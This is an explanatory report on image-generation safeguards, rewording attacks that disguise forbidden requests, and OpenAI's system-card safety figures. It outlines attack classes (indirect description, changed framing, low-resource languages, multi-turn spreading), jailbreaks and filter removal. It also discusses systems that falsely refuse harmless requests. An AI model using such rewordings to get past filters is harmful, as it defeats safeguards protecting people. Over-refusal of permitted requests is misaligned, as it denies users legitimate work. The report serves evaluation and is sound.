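# Safety claims for new image-generation models, and how they hold up when forbidden requests are reworded

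## How image systems block forbidden pictures, and what "safer" can mean

An image model is a trained neural network that turns a written request (a prompt), sometimes with a picture attached, into a new image. Most people use one only as part of an image system, such as the picture tool inside ChatGPT, which combines the model with a set of checks added by the company, called the safeguard stack. The same model can behave very differently in two systems. For *OVERT*, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound risky, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) sent prompts involving private individuals to OpenAI's image model DALL·E 3 through its programming interface and through ChatGPT. The programming interface refused 7.5% of them and ChatGPT refused 88%.

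Each company writes its own rules on what its system must not draw, usually covering sexual content, graphic violence, hate and self-harm. As a harmless example, suppose a company forbids pictures of umbrellas and a user wants a picture of one.

### One request, layer by layer

Since 2023, OpenAI has described its safety layers in system cards, which it publishes with new models to document their risks and tests. The general order of the layers has changed little. In the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), dated 8 September, OpenAI says the model's safety layers have the same foundations as those of Images 2.0. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for Images 2.6.

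The first safeguard comes before any request, when the company chooses the pictures the model learns from. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company tried to remove the most explicit sexual and violent pictures and some hate symbols. It also relaxed its broad filters and used narrower ones instead, partly because the broad ones had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women.

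*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering unsafe pictures out of the training data reduced unsafe output but did not eliminate it. The researchers trained the same model on collections that differed in size and in their share of unsafe pictures, then had an automatic classifier judge 10,000 images from each version. When 9.6% of the training pictures were flagged as unsafe, 26.4% of the output was unsafe, compared with 16.6% when none were flagged. Nine in ten of the test prompts were adversarial, meaning that they aimed at unsafe content, and these accounted for the whole difference. On harmless prompts, the rate stayed near 1% whatever the training data. Even after the researchers removed every picture that any of four classifiers had flagged, 13.6% of the output was unsafe. They suspect that the model composes forbidden scenes out of harmless parts.

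Developers can also retrain a finished model to remove a concept from it. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) reports that the retrained model may block prompts containing the exact words the developers used to remove the concept, but often still produces the forbidden picture when a prompt describes it less directly.

A chat model usually reads the user's request first. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator that followed DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, treats the chat model as the first line of defence because it can decline to start the image generator. In the DALL·E 3 system, the chat model also rewrote each request, adding detail and removing the names of public figures. Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025), in *Exposing the Guardrails*, point out that a language model's refusals can vary between identical prompts, so a request that is refused once may pass on the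 next try.

The prompt filter comes next. It is built only to read the request and block it if necessary. The crudest kind is a list of banned words. A better kind converts the request into numbers that represent its meaning and measures how close they are to those of forbidden topics. OpenAI's newer systems use a third kind. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a model that OpenAI trained to reason about a prompt's intent and the company's content policies.

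The system also checks any photograph the user uploads for editing. OpenAI's 2025 system compared uploads with a database of known child abuse material. A separate classifier estimated whether an upload showed a real-looking child, because the company did not allow edits of such pictures at launch. Images 2.5 also analyzes the picture and the instruction together, which can catch a harmful edit even if each looks innocent alone.

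The image model then draws the picture, and training can also affect this step. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about a request before drawing, and says the company trained this mode to turn a forbidden request into a permitted picture. If umbrellas were forbidden, a user who asked for one might get a person in a raincoat.

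The output filter checks the finished image and can withhold it. Because it checks the image and not the prompt, it is harder to evade by rewording a request. But while building the output filter for DALL·E 3, OpenAI's engineers found that it struggled with pictures in which only a small area broke the rules. They pasted offensive patches into harmless images to train it on such cases, and pasted harmless patches into others so that it would not simply learn to detect pasting.

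Account monitoring is the last layer, and it works after misuse has happened. For biological risks, OpenAI combines automated review of conversations with human reviewers, and it suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse. Suspension may stop further attempts, but it cannot take back a picture the user already has. A test that only counts pictures will miss the effect of suspensions.

### Rewording attacks

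A rewording attack, also called adversarial rephrasing, puts a forbidden request in different words so that it passes the checks and the model still draws the forbidden content. The attack fails if the checks block the request, or if the new wording is so vague that the model draws something harmless.

Researchers have described many variants, which fall into a few broad classes:

- **Indirect description.** The user describes how the thing looks or what it does and leaves out its name, a weakness of prompt filters that OpenAI reported from its own early tests in 2023.
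- **Change of framing.** The user places the same picture in a setting that the rules treat leniently, such as a history lesson or a film, and such settings exist because OpenAI, for one, generally allows violence in artistic or fictional contexts and hateful symbols in educational ones.
- **Change of language.** The user writes in a language for which there was little training text, where, as Villa and colleagues note, safety training done mainly in English tends to carry over badly.
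- **Several turns.** The user spreads the request over a conversation in which no single message asks for anything forbidden, so that a test made of single prompts will never meet the problem.

Two other kinds of attack belong to a different subject. In one, the attacker puts the harmful material or a hidden instruction into an uploaded image, and the wording of the request matters little. In the other, someone downloads a publicly available model and deletes the surrounding filters, or trains the model further to change its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Further training can also make a model less safe by accident. When Friedrich and colleagues trained their cleanest model further on a small set of attractive and entirely safe pictures, its unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points.

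### Counting failures

Most studies of reworded requests report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield a forbidden image. This rate depends on what counts as an attempt and on how a judge, which may be a person or a program, decides whether each image breaks the rules.

In the example of the company that forbids umbrellas, suppose a tester writes ten reworded prompts and runs each three times, for 30 tries. The prompt filter passes them all. The model draws an umbrella in 16 of the 30 pictures, and the output filter withholds 12 of those, so four pictures of umbrellas reach the tester. One prompt produces two of the four, on its first and third tries, and two other prompts produce one each, on their second or third tries.

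| What counts as an attempt | Forbidden results | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each image | 4 of 30 | 13% |
| Each prompt, first try only | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Each prompt, best of three tries | 3 of 10 | 30% |

All three rates correctly describe the same test session. The best-of-three rate fits an attacker who is willing to retry and needs only one picture. The per-image rate is closer to measuring how much the output filter has to catch. If two studies count differently, a rate of 30% in one and 10% in the other doesn't show that the second system is three times as safe.

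Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken comparing attack success rates from different tests to a medical trial that compares one group's three-year survival with another's two-year survival. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which forbidden goals the tester samples and what resources the attacker has. Two rates can be compared only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each test measures its own probability accurately, and a larger sample doesn't fix a failure of either condition.

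Real tests show how much these choices can change a result. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) made three images per prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one image broke the rules. They also rescored the images from one run of an earlier attack method, using a judge they had checked against human opinion. Under this judge, the run succeeded on 6.7% of prompts, or 2.9% of images, compared with 73.3% of prompts under the original judge.

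Recall is the share of forbidden images or requests that a filter catches. The umbrella company's output filter caught 12 of 16, a recall of 75%. OpenAI computes recall for the Images 2.0 stack per image. A grader marks which generated pictures break the rules, and the company then works out how many of those the prompt layer, the image layer, or either of them would have caught. Judges can also be measured by recall, and by precision, the share of their alarms that are right. On pictures from DALL·E 3, Kharlapenko and colleagues found that NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, caught 8% of the violations that human reviewers had confirmed. Another common judge, InternVL2, caught 79%, but only 35% of its alarms were right. A study that relies on NudeNet will therefore miss most successful attacks, and relying on InternVL2 will lead it to count many failed attacks as successes.

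A false refusal occurs when a system refuses a request that the rules allow. If the tester also sends the umbrella company 20 requests for mushrooms and tents, and the system refuses three of them, the false refusal rate is 15%. A low attack success rate means little without the false refusal rate, because a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

The last choice is whether to fix the prompts in advance or adapt them during the test. With a fixed test set, the tester runs the same prompts on each model, which allows a clean comparison between versions. OpenAI used a fixed set for Images 2.5 and explicitly cautioned that its findings apply to that set. In an adaptive test, the tester changes the next attempts based on earlier results, as a determined user would.

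The difference between fixed and adaptive tests is clearest in research on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) argues that fixed test sets measure whether a defence recognises known attacks, but not how it performs once the attacker reformulates them. The two kinds of test can even rank defences in opposite order. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two ways of training the language model GPT-OSS-20B to resist prompt injection. The method that did better on the fixed tests let through 57.4% of attacks from an adaptive attacker, against 37.0% for the other method. Those percentages should not be applied to image systems, but the reversal is a good reason to ask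 which kind of test a safety claim is based on.

### Three meanings of "safer"

The claim that a new image system is safer can mean at least three things. The model may produce fewer forbidden images, the filters may catch more of those it produces, or the company may have adopted a stricter policy, so that the system now refuses requests it used to allow.

Simple arithmetic links the first two:

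share of images that are forbidden and shown = share that are forbidden × (1 − recall)

Suppose the umbrella company releases a new version, and the tester repeats the 30 tries. The model now draws only 10 umbrellas, down from 16. The output filter catches five of them, so its recall has dropped from 75% to 50%, and five umbrellas reach the tester where four did before. The system as a whole is slightly worse, even though the model is safer. OpenAI's tests showed similar patterns. In its tests of Images 2.0, the thinking mode drew fewer forbidden pictures, but the filters missed a larger share of them. In its tests of Images 2.5, the Flare model drew fewer than its sibling Sunburst, but slightly more got through. One possible reason is that a better model stops drawing the blatant cases and leaves the filters with the hard ones.

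A model's measured safety can change when only the policy changes. DALL·E 3 had measures meant to prevent any picture of a public figure. In March 2025 OpenAI began to allow pictures of adult public figures, subject to its other rules, and let those who objected opt out. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* quotes Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at the company, defending the looser approach by arguing that employees of AI laboratories should not decide what people may create. An ordinary portrait of a president would thus count as a failure under the 2023 rules but be allowed under the 2025 rules. Similarly, if the umbrella company decided to allow parasols, and two of the four umbrellas in the first test were parasols, its attack success rate per image would fall from 13% to 7% for the same set of pictures.

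Systems that handle harmful prompts more safely also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.898 between the two across the models and categories in their benchmark, and in OpenAI's 2025 tests, chat refusals improved safety but also increased false refusals. The benchmark covers models of that period and leaves out reworded attacks, so it cannot show that the trade-off is unavoidable. The results do suggest checking the false refusal rate before crediting a company with a better filter, because a filter can catch more harmful prompts simply by blocking more of everything.

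The longest comparison across versions shows how hard it is to separate these meanings. Friedrich and colleagues ran one set of prompts on 17 downloadable models released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that the unsafe share of the output rose by about six percentage points a year. More capable models draw everything more convincingly, including forbidden scenes, and that is enough to raise the measured rate, so the researchers do not conclude that developers have become careless. Developers' policies also differ in scope, so a company that set out to block only illegal material may have met its own standard and still do badly on a broader one.

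## What companies say about safety when they release a new image model

OpenAI usually publishes a release post for customers alongside the system card for a new image model. These documents run from DALL·E 3 in 2023 to Images 2.6 in November 2026, long enough to see how the company's claims have changed. Google, Microsoft, Black Forest Labs, Meta and xAI also release image models, but their wording can't be inferred from OpenAI's.

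OpenAI makes four kinds of safety claims. It lists its safeguards, compares the new version with the last one, publishes a measured failure rate, and promises to watch for misuse and fix what it finds. Each kind of claim would take different evidence to disprove, and for some kinds only OpenAI has that evidence.

### OpenAI's documents from DALL·E 3 to Images 2.6

In the DALL·E 3 system card, OpenAI described its safeguards and some problems from early testing. In March 2025, it released its next image generator, built into the language model GPT-4o. OpenAI said this generator was significantly more capable than the DALL·E 3 series and that its new capabilities brought some new risks.

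In the GPT-4o addendum, OpenAI compared the new generator with DALL·E 3 only on bias, not on forbidden pictures. When a prompt asked for a person without giving details, 90% of the people DALL·E 3 drew were classified as white, compared with 67% for the new generator. A fair comparison on forbidden pictures would have been difficult because OpenAI was loosening its rules at the same time. It described its approach to borderline violence, and to humour that might amount to bullying, as more permissive than its DALL·E policies.

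OpenAI recruited outside red teamers, people who deliberately try to make a system misbehave, to test the GPT-4o image generator. It found them through its own network and the data company Scale AI, and they could develop their own jailbreaks, or ways around the safeguards. OpenAI then turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test of the safeguards. It ran similar tests using machine-written conversations and prompts modelled on real use. For all three tests, it published how often the safeguards failed and how often they wrongly refused a request.

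OpenAI released its next model, GPT-image-1.5, in December 2025. OpenAI's *Nowość* (2025), the Polish edition of the release post, opens with claims of precise editing and image generation up to four times as fast. When Images 2.0 followed in April 2026, OpenAI said its safety stack was built on the same foundations as version 1.5's, with additional safeguards. The Images 2.0 card compares two modes of the new model numerically but gives no failure rate for version 1.5, so readers cannot tell whether the new system did better.

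For the Images 2.5 card, from September 2026, OpenAI ran the same prompts on Images 2.0 and on both 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare. It broke the results down by policy area and tested the differences for statistical significance. It concluded that the new models generally perform "on par with or better than" Images 2.0.

OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026 with a system card that it says covers safety evaluations and safeguards. Arab48's Arabic news report *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026) says the company tested the new models with 3,077 difficult prompts and found no statistically significant overall difference from version 2.5.

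The new version can also make short animations (GIFs), which filters designed for still pictures can miss because every frame may be harmless while the movement or the order of the frames breaks the rules. OpenAI added safeguards for GIFs, some stricter than those for still images, but acknowledged that violations involving motion remain hard to detect. Arab48 gives no separate failure rate for GIFs.

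| Model and date | Main safety claim | Forbidden images that got past the safeguards in OpenAI's test | False refusals published | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o image generation, March 2025 | Several layers of safeguards, with looser rules than DALL·E | 2.9% of conversations based on red teamers' attempts | Yes | Yes, from OpenAI's network and Scale AI |
| Images 2.0, April 2026 | Same foundations as 1.5, plus additional safeguards | 0.9% of images in standard mode, 0.8% in thinking mode | No | A bioweapons expert, whose affiliation the card does not give |
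| Images 2.5, September 2026 | Generally on par with or better than 2.0 | 1.09% of prompts for Sunburst, 1.41% for Flare | No | None mentioned |
| Images 2.6, November 2026 | No significant overall difference from 2.5 | 1.72% for Sunburst, 2.14% for Flare | None in Arab48's report | None in Arab48's report |

Failure rates from different cards can't be compared directly. Images 2.0 had a rate of 0.9% in its own card, but 1.64% when OpenAI tested it again for the Images 2.5 card. The rise from 1.09% to 1.72% for Sunburst therefore doesn't show that version 2.6 is worse. Showing that would require version 2.5's result on the newer test, which Arab48 does not report.

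The cards have improved in some ways since 2025 and become less informative in others. By version 2.5, OpenAI was comparing versions and reporting statistical tests, which it had not done for forbidden images in the GPT-4o addendum. But the Images 2.0 and 2.5 cards give no false refusal rates and mention no outside red teamers, though outsiders may still have tested the systems.

Customers who read only the release posts learn much less about safety. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) has a short paragraph on safety that links to the card and mentions checks on prompts and images. The post gives figures for the model's speed and for how many images people create each week, but not for its safety. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) has headings on faster work, GIFs, developer tools, and pricing and availability, but none on safety.

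### Lists of safeguards

Most of the safety text in the cards describes checks in cautious terms. In the GPT-4o addendum, OpenAI says it aims to prevent erotic imagery and seeks to block certain pictures of public figures. In the Images 2.0 card, it describes filters "designed to block" requests that may break the rules. OpenAI is claiming that the checks exist and explaining what they are for. A forbidden picture that gets through does not disprove these claims, because a working filter can miss some.

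Disproving such a claim would require evidence that a check was missing or switched off. Suppose the umbrella company says that it examines every finished picture. A tester asks for an umbrella 100 times on the company's website and gets two, then makes the same requests in its phone app and gets 100. The two umbrellas from the website are compatible with the claim, but the app's results strongly suggest that the check isn't running there. This is a realistic concern for a product that people can use in several ways, since DALL·E 3 refused far fewer requests about private individuals through its programming interface than through ChatGPT. OpenAI offers Images 2.5 in ChatGPT, in its coding product Codex and through a programming interface for developers, so a test of one doesn't show what happens in the others.

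Specific rules are easier to check than general descriptions. In March 2025, OpenAI said it had added a refusal for requests to imitate a living artist's style, and that public figures could opt out of being depicted. A tester would have strong evidence against the first claim if the system imitated all 50 living artists they named, and good evidence against the second if it kept depicting a politician who had opted out.

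The lists are also a poor guide to what has changed between versions. The Images 2.0 card lists a better safety reasoning model, evaluation closer to real use, and expanded monitoring as recent improvements. Less than five months later, the Images 2.5 card lists the same three in nearly the same words. Some of these improvements may have continued over the summer, but readers can't tell from the list alone. The descriptions of individual layers are more useful. In April, OpenAI said that safety classifiers checked the request before it reached the image model. By September, it described this step as policy checks based on a language model, and it had added intent to what the later monitor was trained to reason about.

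OpenAI also changed how it supported its claim about cyber risk. In the Images 2.0 card, it argued that it had no evidence of a meaningful risk because an image model cannot write and run code. For Images 2.5, it tested the models with questions from its cyber and biology evaluations, told them to draw their reasoning and final answer as a picture, and graded the answer. Neither model crossed the company's threshold for high capability in either field. The test is better support than the earlier argument because its result could have contradicted the claim.

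### Comparisons with the previous version

A tester can check a claim that a new system is as safe as the old one by running both on the same prompts, with the same judge. If the new system reliably lets more forbidden images through, the claim is false. The test requires access to both versions and enough prompts to distinguish a real difference from chance.

Detecting a change in the failure rate reliably takes many prompts when failures are rare. OpenAI compared Images 2.5 with Images 2.0 using an exact McNemar test, which considers only the prompts on which the two versions had different outcomes and calculates how likely chance alone is to produce a split at least that uneven. Suppose the umbrella company tries the same 40 prompts on each version. The old version shows an umbrella on one prompt, and the new version shows one on that prompt and two others. The failure rate has tripled,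 from 2.5% to 7.5%. But the versions differ on only two prompts, and two coin tosses land the same way half the time, so the company could truthfully say that the regression was not statistically significant.

OpenAI says the minor regressions of Images 2.5 were not significant. Both new models had a slightly higher failure rate than Images 2.0 in one policy area, violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. OpenAI's conclusion allows for this exception with the word "generally". The overall failure rates were lower, but not significantly. The share of prompts that led to a safe picture before the safeguards acted did increase significantly. The test therefore supports the claim that the new models draw forbidden content less often, but it doesn't show whether less of it gets past the safeguards.

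Finding no significant difference is also weaker than showing that two systems are equally safe. To show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one, medical researchers first decide how much worse they would tolerate, then test whether the true difference could be larger. OpenAI states no such margin in the Images 2.5 card, and without one, a small test can make almost any two systems look on par.

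If each version is compared only with the one before, a series of small declines in safety could go unnoticed, even if the last version is clearly worse than the first. There is no evidence that this has happened to OpenAI's image systems. The company could rule it out by running an old version, such as Images 2.0, alongside every new one on the same prompts.

Two systems with the same failure rate can also differ in how much harm they do, because the published rates count every forbidden image equally. OpenAI warns that the greater realism of Images 2.5 could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes. If the new system lets through as many fake photographs of a politician as the old one, but each is harder to recognise as fake, the likely damage is greater.

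None of this is a claim that the safeguards cannot be bypassed. OpenAI's table for Images 2.5 has a column for forbidden images that the safeguards would not have blocked, and the overall figures in that column are above zero. If a journalist gets one forbidden image by rewording a request, the safeguards have failed, but that failure does not contradict what OpenAI reported.

The comparison also does not measure reworded requests separately. All the test prompts were meant to produce forbidden images, but OpenAI does not say how many disguised the request. It puts jailbreak attempts in the same category as religious satire, compromising depictions of real people and several other things. The published averages would not show whether Images 2.5 had become better at refusing blunt requests but worse at spotting disguised ones.

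### Measured rates

Another tester would need OpenAI's prompts and automatic grader to check a failure rate by rerunning the test, but the Images 2.5 card includes neither. There are good reasons to keep the prompts private, since users could copy the ones that worked and developers could train a system to pass that particular test. An independent auditor could avoid both problems by running the prompts under a confidentiality agreement.

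Outside researchers can test a model's safety with their own prompts. *A Safety Report* gives results for two image models from other companies on a public benchmark, T2ISafety. Google's Nano Banana Pro had a safe rate of 52%, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 had 40%. Neither rate can be compared with the 99% that OpenAI reported for Images 2.0, which came from different prompts and different rules for judging the pictures. Comparing Nano Banana Pro with Seedream is more informative because both were tested on the same benchmark.

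The two models also failed in different ways. Nano Banana Pro tended to change the prompt to make the picture safer, while Seedream either blocked a request or, when its filters missed it, often drew something highly toxic. A single safe rate doesn't show this difference. Someone choosing a model for a children's app may care as much about how bad the failures are as about how often they happen.

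OpenAI's cards report some test results without the figures readers would need to check them. For Images 2.0, OpenAI had a bioweapons expert examine pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances. In limited cases, the expert judged them accurate enough to help. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards it uses for models with high biological capability, and tested its monitor on 772 images of this kind. It said the monitor's recall and precision were comparable to those of its similar systems for text, but gave no figures. OpenAI repeated the comparison for Images 2.5 without giving the number of images.

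The rates also don't measure how often ordinary users see forbidden images. OpenAI makes this point about its test prompts in both cards, and Arab48 reports the same caution for Images 2.6. A failure rate of about 2% doesn't apply to everything people make with the product, because most users are not trying to break the rules. Even a tiny rate could matter, though. In November, OpenAI put its output at 4 billion images a week. If one in a million were forbidden and got through, that would be 4,000 a week. OpenAI could estimate the true rate by having reviewers examine a random sample of finished images.

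### Promises to monitor and fix

OpenAI has promised since at least 2025 to keep working on safety after a release. In the GPT-4o addendum, OpenAI said it would monitor how people used the ability to depict public figures and adjust its policies if needed. It also acknowledged that some bullying might be apparent only to its target, and invited people to report abuse through its help center.

It is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to improve its safeguards if the promise has no deadline and no definition of success. If a reported failure persists six months later, the company can say that it is still improving them. A stronger promise would specify the failure, a date for the fix and the test that the repaired system must pass. An outsider could then repeat the original attempt, along with close variations, and run the same tests after the next release to check whether the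 failure had returned.

A company that promises to adjust its policies may later loosen them. When OpenAI barred users from editing uploaded photographs of children in March 2025, it said that it would consider whether it could safely allow such edits later. It is reasonable to review a restriction after seeing how people use a product, but a policy change should not count as a safety improvement just because it followed monitoring.

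In the Images 2.0 and 2.5 cards, OpenAI says it has expanded its monitoring, but it doesn't report how many accounts it has suspended or which failures the monitoring uncovered. Those details would help readers judge whether the monitoring works, although a rise in suspensions might mean either better detection or more misuse.

In November 2026 OpenAI made more specific commitments on child sexual abuse material. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, ChatGPT will remove a conversation flagged for an attempt to obtain such material, show a warning and pause the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account and a report to law enforcement. These commitments are specific enough that OpenAI could be shown to have broken them, but outsiders cannot test them by making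 the requests, so the evidence would have to come from the company's records, preferably through an independent audit.

OpenAI also released a classifier that helps safety teams find abusive images, including new ones that do not match any database. Business Standard reports that in early internal tests, the classifier cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive images as the company's existing system. The images it flagged were also about twice as likely to contain abuse. This follows almost directly from the first result, because finding the same number of abusive images among about half as many flagged ones nearly doubles the share that is abusive.

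This claim is easier for outsiders to check than the failure rates of the image models. OpenAI (2026) published a model card for the classifier with sections on partner testing and known limitations. Vetted organisations can use the tool for free. A child-safety organisation that already reviews such material could run the classifier alongside its current system and compare how many images each flags and how many of those are abusive. If the new tool saved little work, or missed many images that the old one found, OpenAI's result would not hold for that organisation's material.

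## The tests that companies run on their own image systems

OpenAI tests its image systems automatically. One program sends many prompts to the system, another judges the resulting images, and the company counts the forbidden images that its safeguards would have missed. The system card for Images 2.0 gives the counts for each stage, so readers can work out how much of the safety came from the model and the filters respectively.

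### Images 2.0: two modes with nearly the same score

OpenAI designed 3,112 prompts to produce forbidden pictures in every policy area it tracks, including violence and sexual content. It made one image from each prompt in standard mode. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. The grader marked 685 images as forbidden. The safeguards would have blocked 658 of these and missed 27. The other 2,427 images were already harmless, so OpenAI counted 3,085 safe outputs, or 99.1%.

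OpenAI ran the same prompts in thinking mode. The first run produced too few forbidden images to measure the filters' recall accurately, so the company ran the prompts again and pooled the results. Of 6,944 images, the grader marked 464 as forbidden, and the safeguards would have missed 58 of those. By this measure, 99.2% of the outputs were safe.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
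| Images made | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden images drawn | 685 (22.0% of images) | 464 (6.7% of images) |
| Caught by the prompt checks | 529 (77.2% of forbidden images) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the image checks | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by at least one of them | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe outputs | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The prompt and image checks often catch the same picture, so their counts add up to more than the number caught.

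The two modes reach almost the same score in different ways. Standard mode drew a forbidden image for more than one prompt in five and depended on the filters to catch it. Thinking mode drew forbidden images less than a third as often, but the filters missed more than three times the share of them. Multiplying the two shares gives the rate of forbidden images that got through:

standard mode: 22.0% × 3.9% ≈ 0.9%

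thinking mode: 6.7% × 12.5% ≈ 0.8%

The difference between 0.9% and 0.8% is too small to show that the two modes differ. With only 27 misses, the true rate for standard mode could plausibly be from 0.6% to 1.3%, and the range for thinking mode is similar.

The risk if the filters failed matters more. If an attacker bypassed all of them without affecting the drawing, the same prompts would produce a forbidden image 22% of the time in standard mode and 7% in thinking mode. Better filters would also help thinking mode more. If they missed only 3.9% of its forbidden images, as they do in standard mode, thinking mode would show a forbidden image about 0.3% of the time.

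OpenAI attributes thinking mode's lower rate to its training to respond to forbidden requests with permitted pictures, which the company calls safe completions. This training may also make the system harder to probe, because a user who gets a harmless picture instead of a refusal may not know whether the system recognised the request as forbidden or misunderstood it. OpenAI describes the training in one sentence of the card and does not report how well it works on reworded requests in particular.

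The training may also explain why the filters did worse in thinking mode, since it would leave them mostly with prompts that look acceptable. This would affect prompt checks more than image checks, and recall fell by 29 percentage points for the prompt checks and 10 for the image checks. OpenAI did not test this explanation.

All of these numbers depend on the grader. OpenAI measured recall only on images that the grader had marked as forbidden, so a forbidden image that both the grader and the filters missed would count as a safe output. Suppose the grader missed one forbidden image in ten, and the filters missed the same ones. Standard mode would then have missed about 103 forbidden images, not 27, and its failure rate would be 3.3%. Ten judgements per image reduce random mistakes, but they don't help if the grader misapplies a rule the same way every time. The best check would be a human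 review of a random sample of the images that the grader passed. OpenAI reports no such review for Images 2.0 or 2.5, though it acknowledges in the later card that its automatic labels may contain errors.

### Images 2.5: three systems on the same prompts

OpenAI tested Images 2.0, Sunburst and Flare side by side and sorted the results into three outcomes. The system produced a safe picture, blocked the request or its result, or showed a forbidden picture.

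| System | Safe picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Sunburst (2.5) | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Flare (2.5) | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |

OpenAI labels both blocked prompts and safe pictures "higher is better". But the three outcomes add up to 100%, so a system that produces more safe pictures will usually have fewer prompts left to block. Both new models showed a smaller share of forbidden pictures and produced a larger share of safe ones, so the significant fall in their share of blocked prompts wasn't a bad result.

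The exact McNemar test that OpenAI used counts only the prompts on which two versions had different outcomes. Suppose there are n such prompts, and k of them defeated the version that failed less often. If neither version is safer, the probability of a split at least that uneven is

p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] ÷ 2ⁿ

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of n. OpenAI calls a difference significant if p is below 0.05. When all n prompts go the same way, the formula reduces to 2 ÷ 2ⁿ, which is 0.063 for five prompts and 0.031 for six. So two versions have to differ on at least six prompts before any result can be significant.

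The results for sexual content show how much this matters. Images 2.0 showed a forbidden picture on 2.07% of the prompts, Flare on 1.04% and Sunburst on 0.52%. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of prompts, but these rates fit four, two and one failures out of 193. (A multiple of 193 is possible, such as eight, four and two failures out of 386.)

Sunburst failed on one of the 193 prompts and Images 2.0 on four, a difference that is far from statistically significant. If Sunburst's failure was on a prompt that Images 2.0 also failed, the models' results differ on three prompts, all in Sunburst's favor, and p is 0.25. If it was on a different prompt, the results differ on five, four of them in Sunburst's favor, and p is 0.375. Even if Sunburst had not failed at all, p would have been 0.125. The test could also have missed a serious decline. If a new model had failed on the same four prompts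 and five others, its failure rate would have been 4.7%, more than double that of Images 2.0, but the difference would not have been significant.

The same calculation from the percentages suggests that Images 2.0 failed on six or more prompts in only three of the nine policy areas: violence, wrongdoing and the mixed category that OpenAI calls "other". In the remaining six, no improvement, however large, could have been significant. OpenAI is right that no difference in forbidden pictures shown was significant, but for most policy areas this is little evidence of whether the new models are safer.

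The test gives much stronger evidence that the new models produce more safe pictures. OpenAI made 40 comparisons of safe and blocked outcomes, overall and by policy area, and 12 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about two. The company did not adjust for the number of comparisons, and many of the 12 are linked, because a prompt that moves from "blocked" to "safe" changes both counts. Even so, the overall shift is unlikely to be due to chance.

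| Policy area | Images 2.0: forbidden picture shown | Flare: shown | Sunburst: shown | Sunburst: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 2.07% | 1.04% | 0.52% | 89.1% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 11.9% |
| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 1.93% | 0.64% | 16.3% |
| Extremism | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 15.4% |
| Self-harm | 1.51% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 22.3% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.71% | 0.35% | 9.2% |
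| Abuse | 2.54% | 2.54% | 1.69% | 25.4% |
| Wrongdoing | 2.45% | 3.27% | 2.86% | 10.2% |
| Other | 2.08% | 1.53% | 1.64% | 23.9% |

Some of these rates are based on very few prompts. The drop from 2.56% to zero for extremism, for example, is consistent with a single failure in 39 prompts.

The last column shows how much Sunburst depends on blocking. For sexual content, it produced a safe picture on about one prompt in ten, and the safeguards blocked almost all the rest. For wrongdoing, the safeguards blocked 10.2% of prompts and let through forbidden pictures on 2.86%. If every blocked prompt would otherwise have produced a forbidden picture, the safeguards missed more than a fifth of the forbidden pictures about wrongdoing, compared with fewer than one in 150 of the sexual ones. One plausible reason is that a filter can detect nudity from the picture alone, while a diagram that would help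 someone commit a crime may look like a harmless one.

The safeguards' strong result on sexual content is reassuring as long as attackers use prompts like OpenAI's. But a rewording attack could weaken protection more here than in any other area, because little else would block the content if a new wording got past the safeguards.

### Why the results don't form a trend

OpenAI's published failure rates have risen with each system card since April, but the increases don't necessarily show that its models have become less safe, because Images 2.0 has two different results.

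The overall rates from September are consistent with 51 failures for Images 2.0, 44 for Flare and 34 for Sunburst out of 3,112 prompts, which is also how many prompts OpenAI used in April. OpenAI doesn't say whether it reused the April prompts, and a few other totals would also fit the rates. If it did reuse them, Images 2.0 failed on 27 in April and 51 in September. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred times, so something probably changed between the two tests.

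The grader may have changed between April and September. OpenAI describes the consensus of ten judgements in the April card but not in the September one, and a stricter grader would find more failures in the same pictures. The filters may have changed too. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner lets the company update its safety policies faster than it could retrain a classifier, and new models often launch with stricter policies. If OpenAI relaxed the rules for Images 2.0 after launch, the product tested in September was less strict than the one tested in April, despite having the same name.

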